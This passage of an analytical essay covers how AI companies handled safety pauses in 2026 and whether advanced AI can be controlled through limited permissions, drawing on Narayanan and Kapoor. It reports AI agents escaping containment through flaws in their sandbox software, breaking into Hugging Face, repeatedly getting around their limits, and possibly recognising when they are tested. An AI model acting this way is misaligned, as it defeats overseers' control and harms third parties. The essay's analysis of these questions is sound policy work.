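### Who bears the cost of stopping

Safety measures have been expensive for OpenAI. It estimates that monitoring model use adds roughly 20 per cent to its computing cost, and says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company that pauses may also fall behind rivals that don't.

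Anthropic changed its policy on pausing in February 2026, before these incidents. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version no longer requires this when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The new policy also sets public goals for safety, but as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, Anthropic says they are not hard commitments.

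The change is evidence that a promise to stop is weakest when stopping would put a company behind its competitors, which may also be when companies are most tempted to take risks. But Anthropic paused some of its training that summer though no firm pledge required it to, and OpenAI gave up a product launch. Safety concerns, public embarrassment and fear of regulation could each explain these decisions, and the pauses alone don't show which mattered most. They were also short and partial, so they don't show what either company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while its rivals continued.

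In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing a delay in advance. But somebody then has to decide what is reasonable. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

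### Control without full understanding

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of advanced AI without fully understanding it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can affect, and propose limiting the power. An organisation can give a system only the permissions it needs for its task, audit it before and during use, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and add safeguards that return it to a safe state when something goes wrong. If a deployment is reversible, the organisation can withdraw the system and restore what it changed.

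Suppose a company lets an agent draft refunds but not pay them, and saves a copy of each customer record before the agent edits it. If the agent drafts a bad refund, an employee can reject it and restore the record without knowing why the agent made the mistake.

Much of what happened in 2026 supports this view, because overseers could have closed the agents' routes to outside systems without inspecting the models' weights. OpenAI also withdrew a model from internal use after the model repeatedly got around its limits. IT Brief UK reports that the company later restored limited access with new controls and had since seen no serious circumvention.

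But permissions work only if the system can't get around them. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to contain them. As agents get better at hacking, their overseers will have to rely more on barriers that don't depend on complicated software, such as physically disconnecting a computer from the internet.

Another objection is that people will not keep permissions narrow, because an agent is more useful when it can do more without asking. A company whose agent can only draft refunds will be tempted to let it pay small ones, then large ones. Many Claude Code users had already set broad rules that let commands run without approval. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex work with less human help.

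Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be more careful than this in important work. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential ones, and that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to make commercial sense. Where these incentives are too weak, regulators could require limits.

Their reply is strongest where the company that grants the permissions also bears the harm from mistakes. A bank loses its own money if its agent makes bad payments, but when OpenAI's agents escaped, they broke into another company, Hugging Face. A system's good record on minor tasks may also be a poor guide to how it would act given a rare opportunity to do serious harm, especially if it can recognise when people are testing it. Still, companies can also tighten permissions. OpenAI cut off internet access for its most advanced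 training after the September escape, even though its researchers had previously found that access useful enough to allow.
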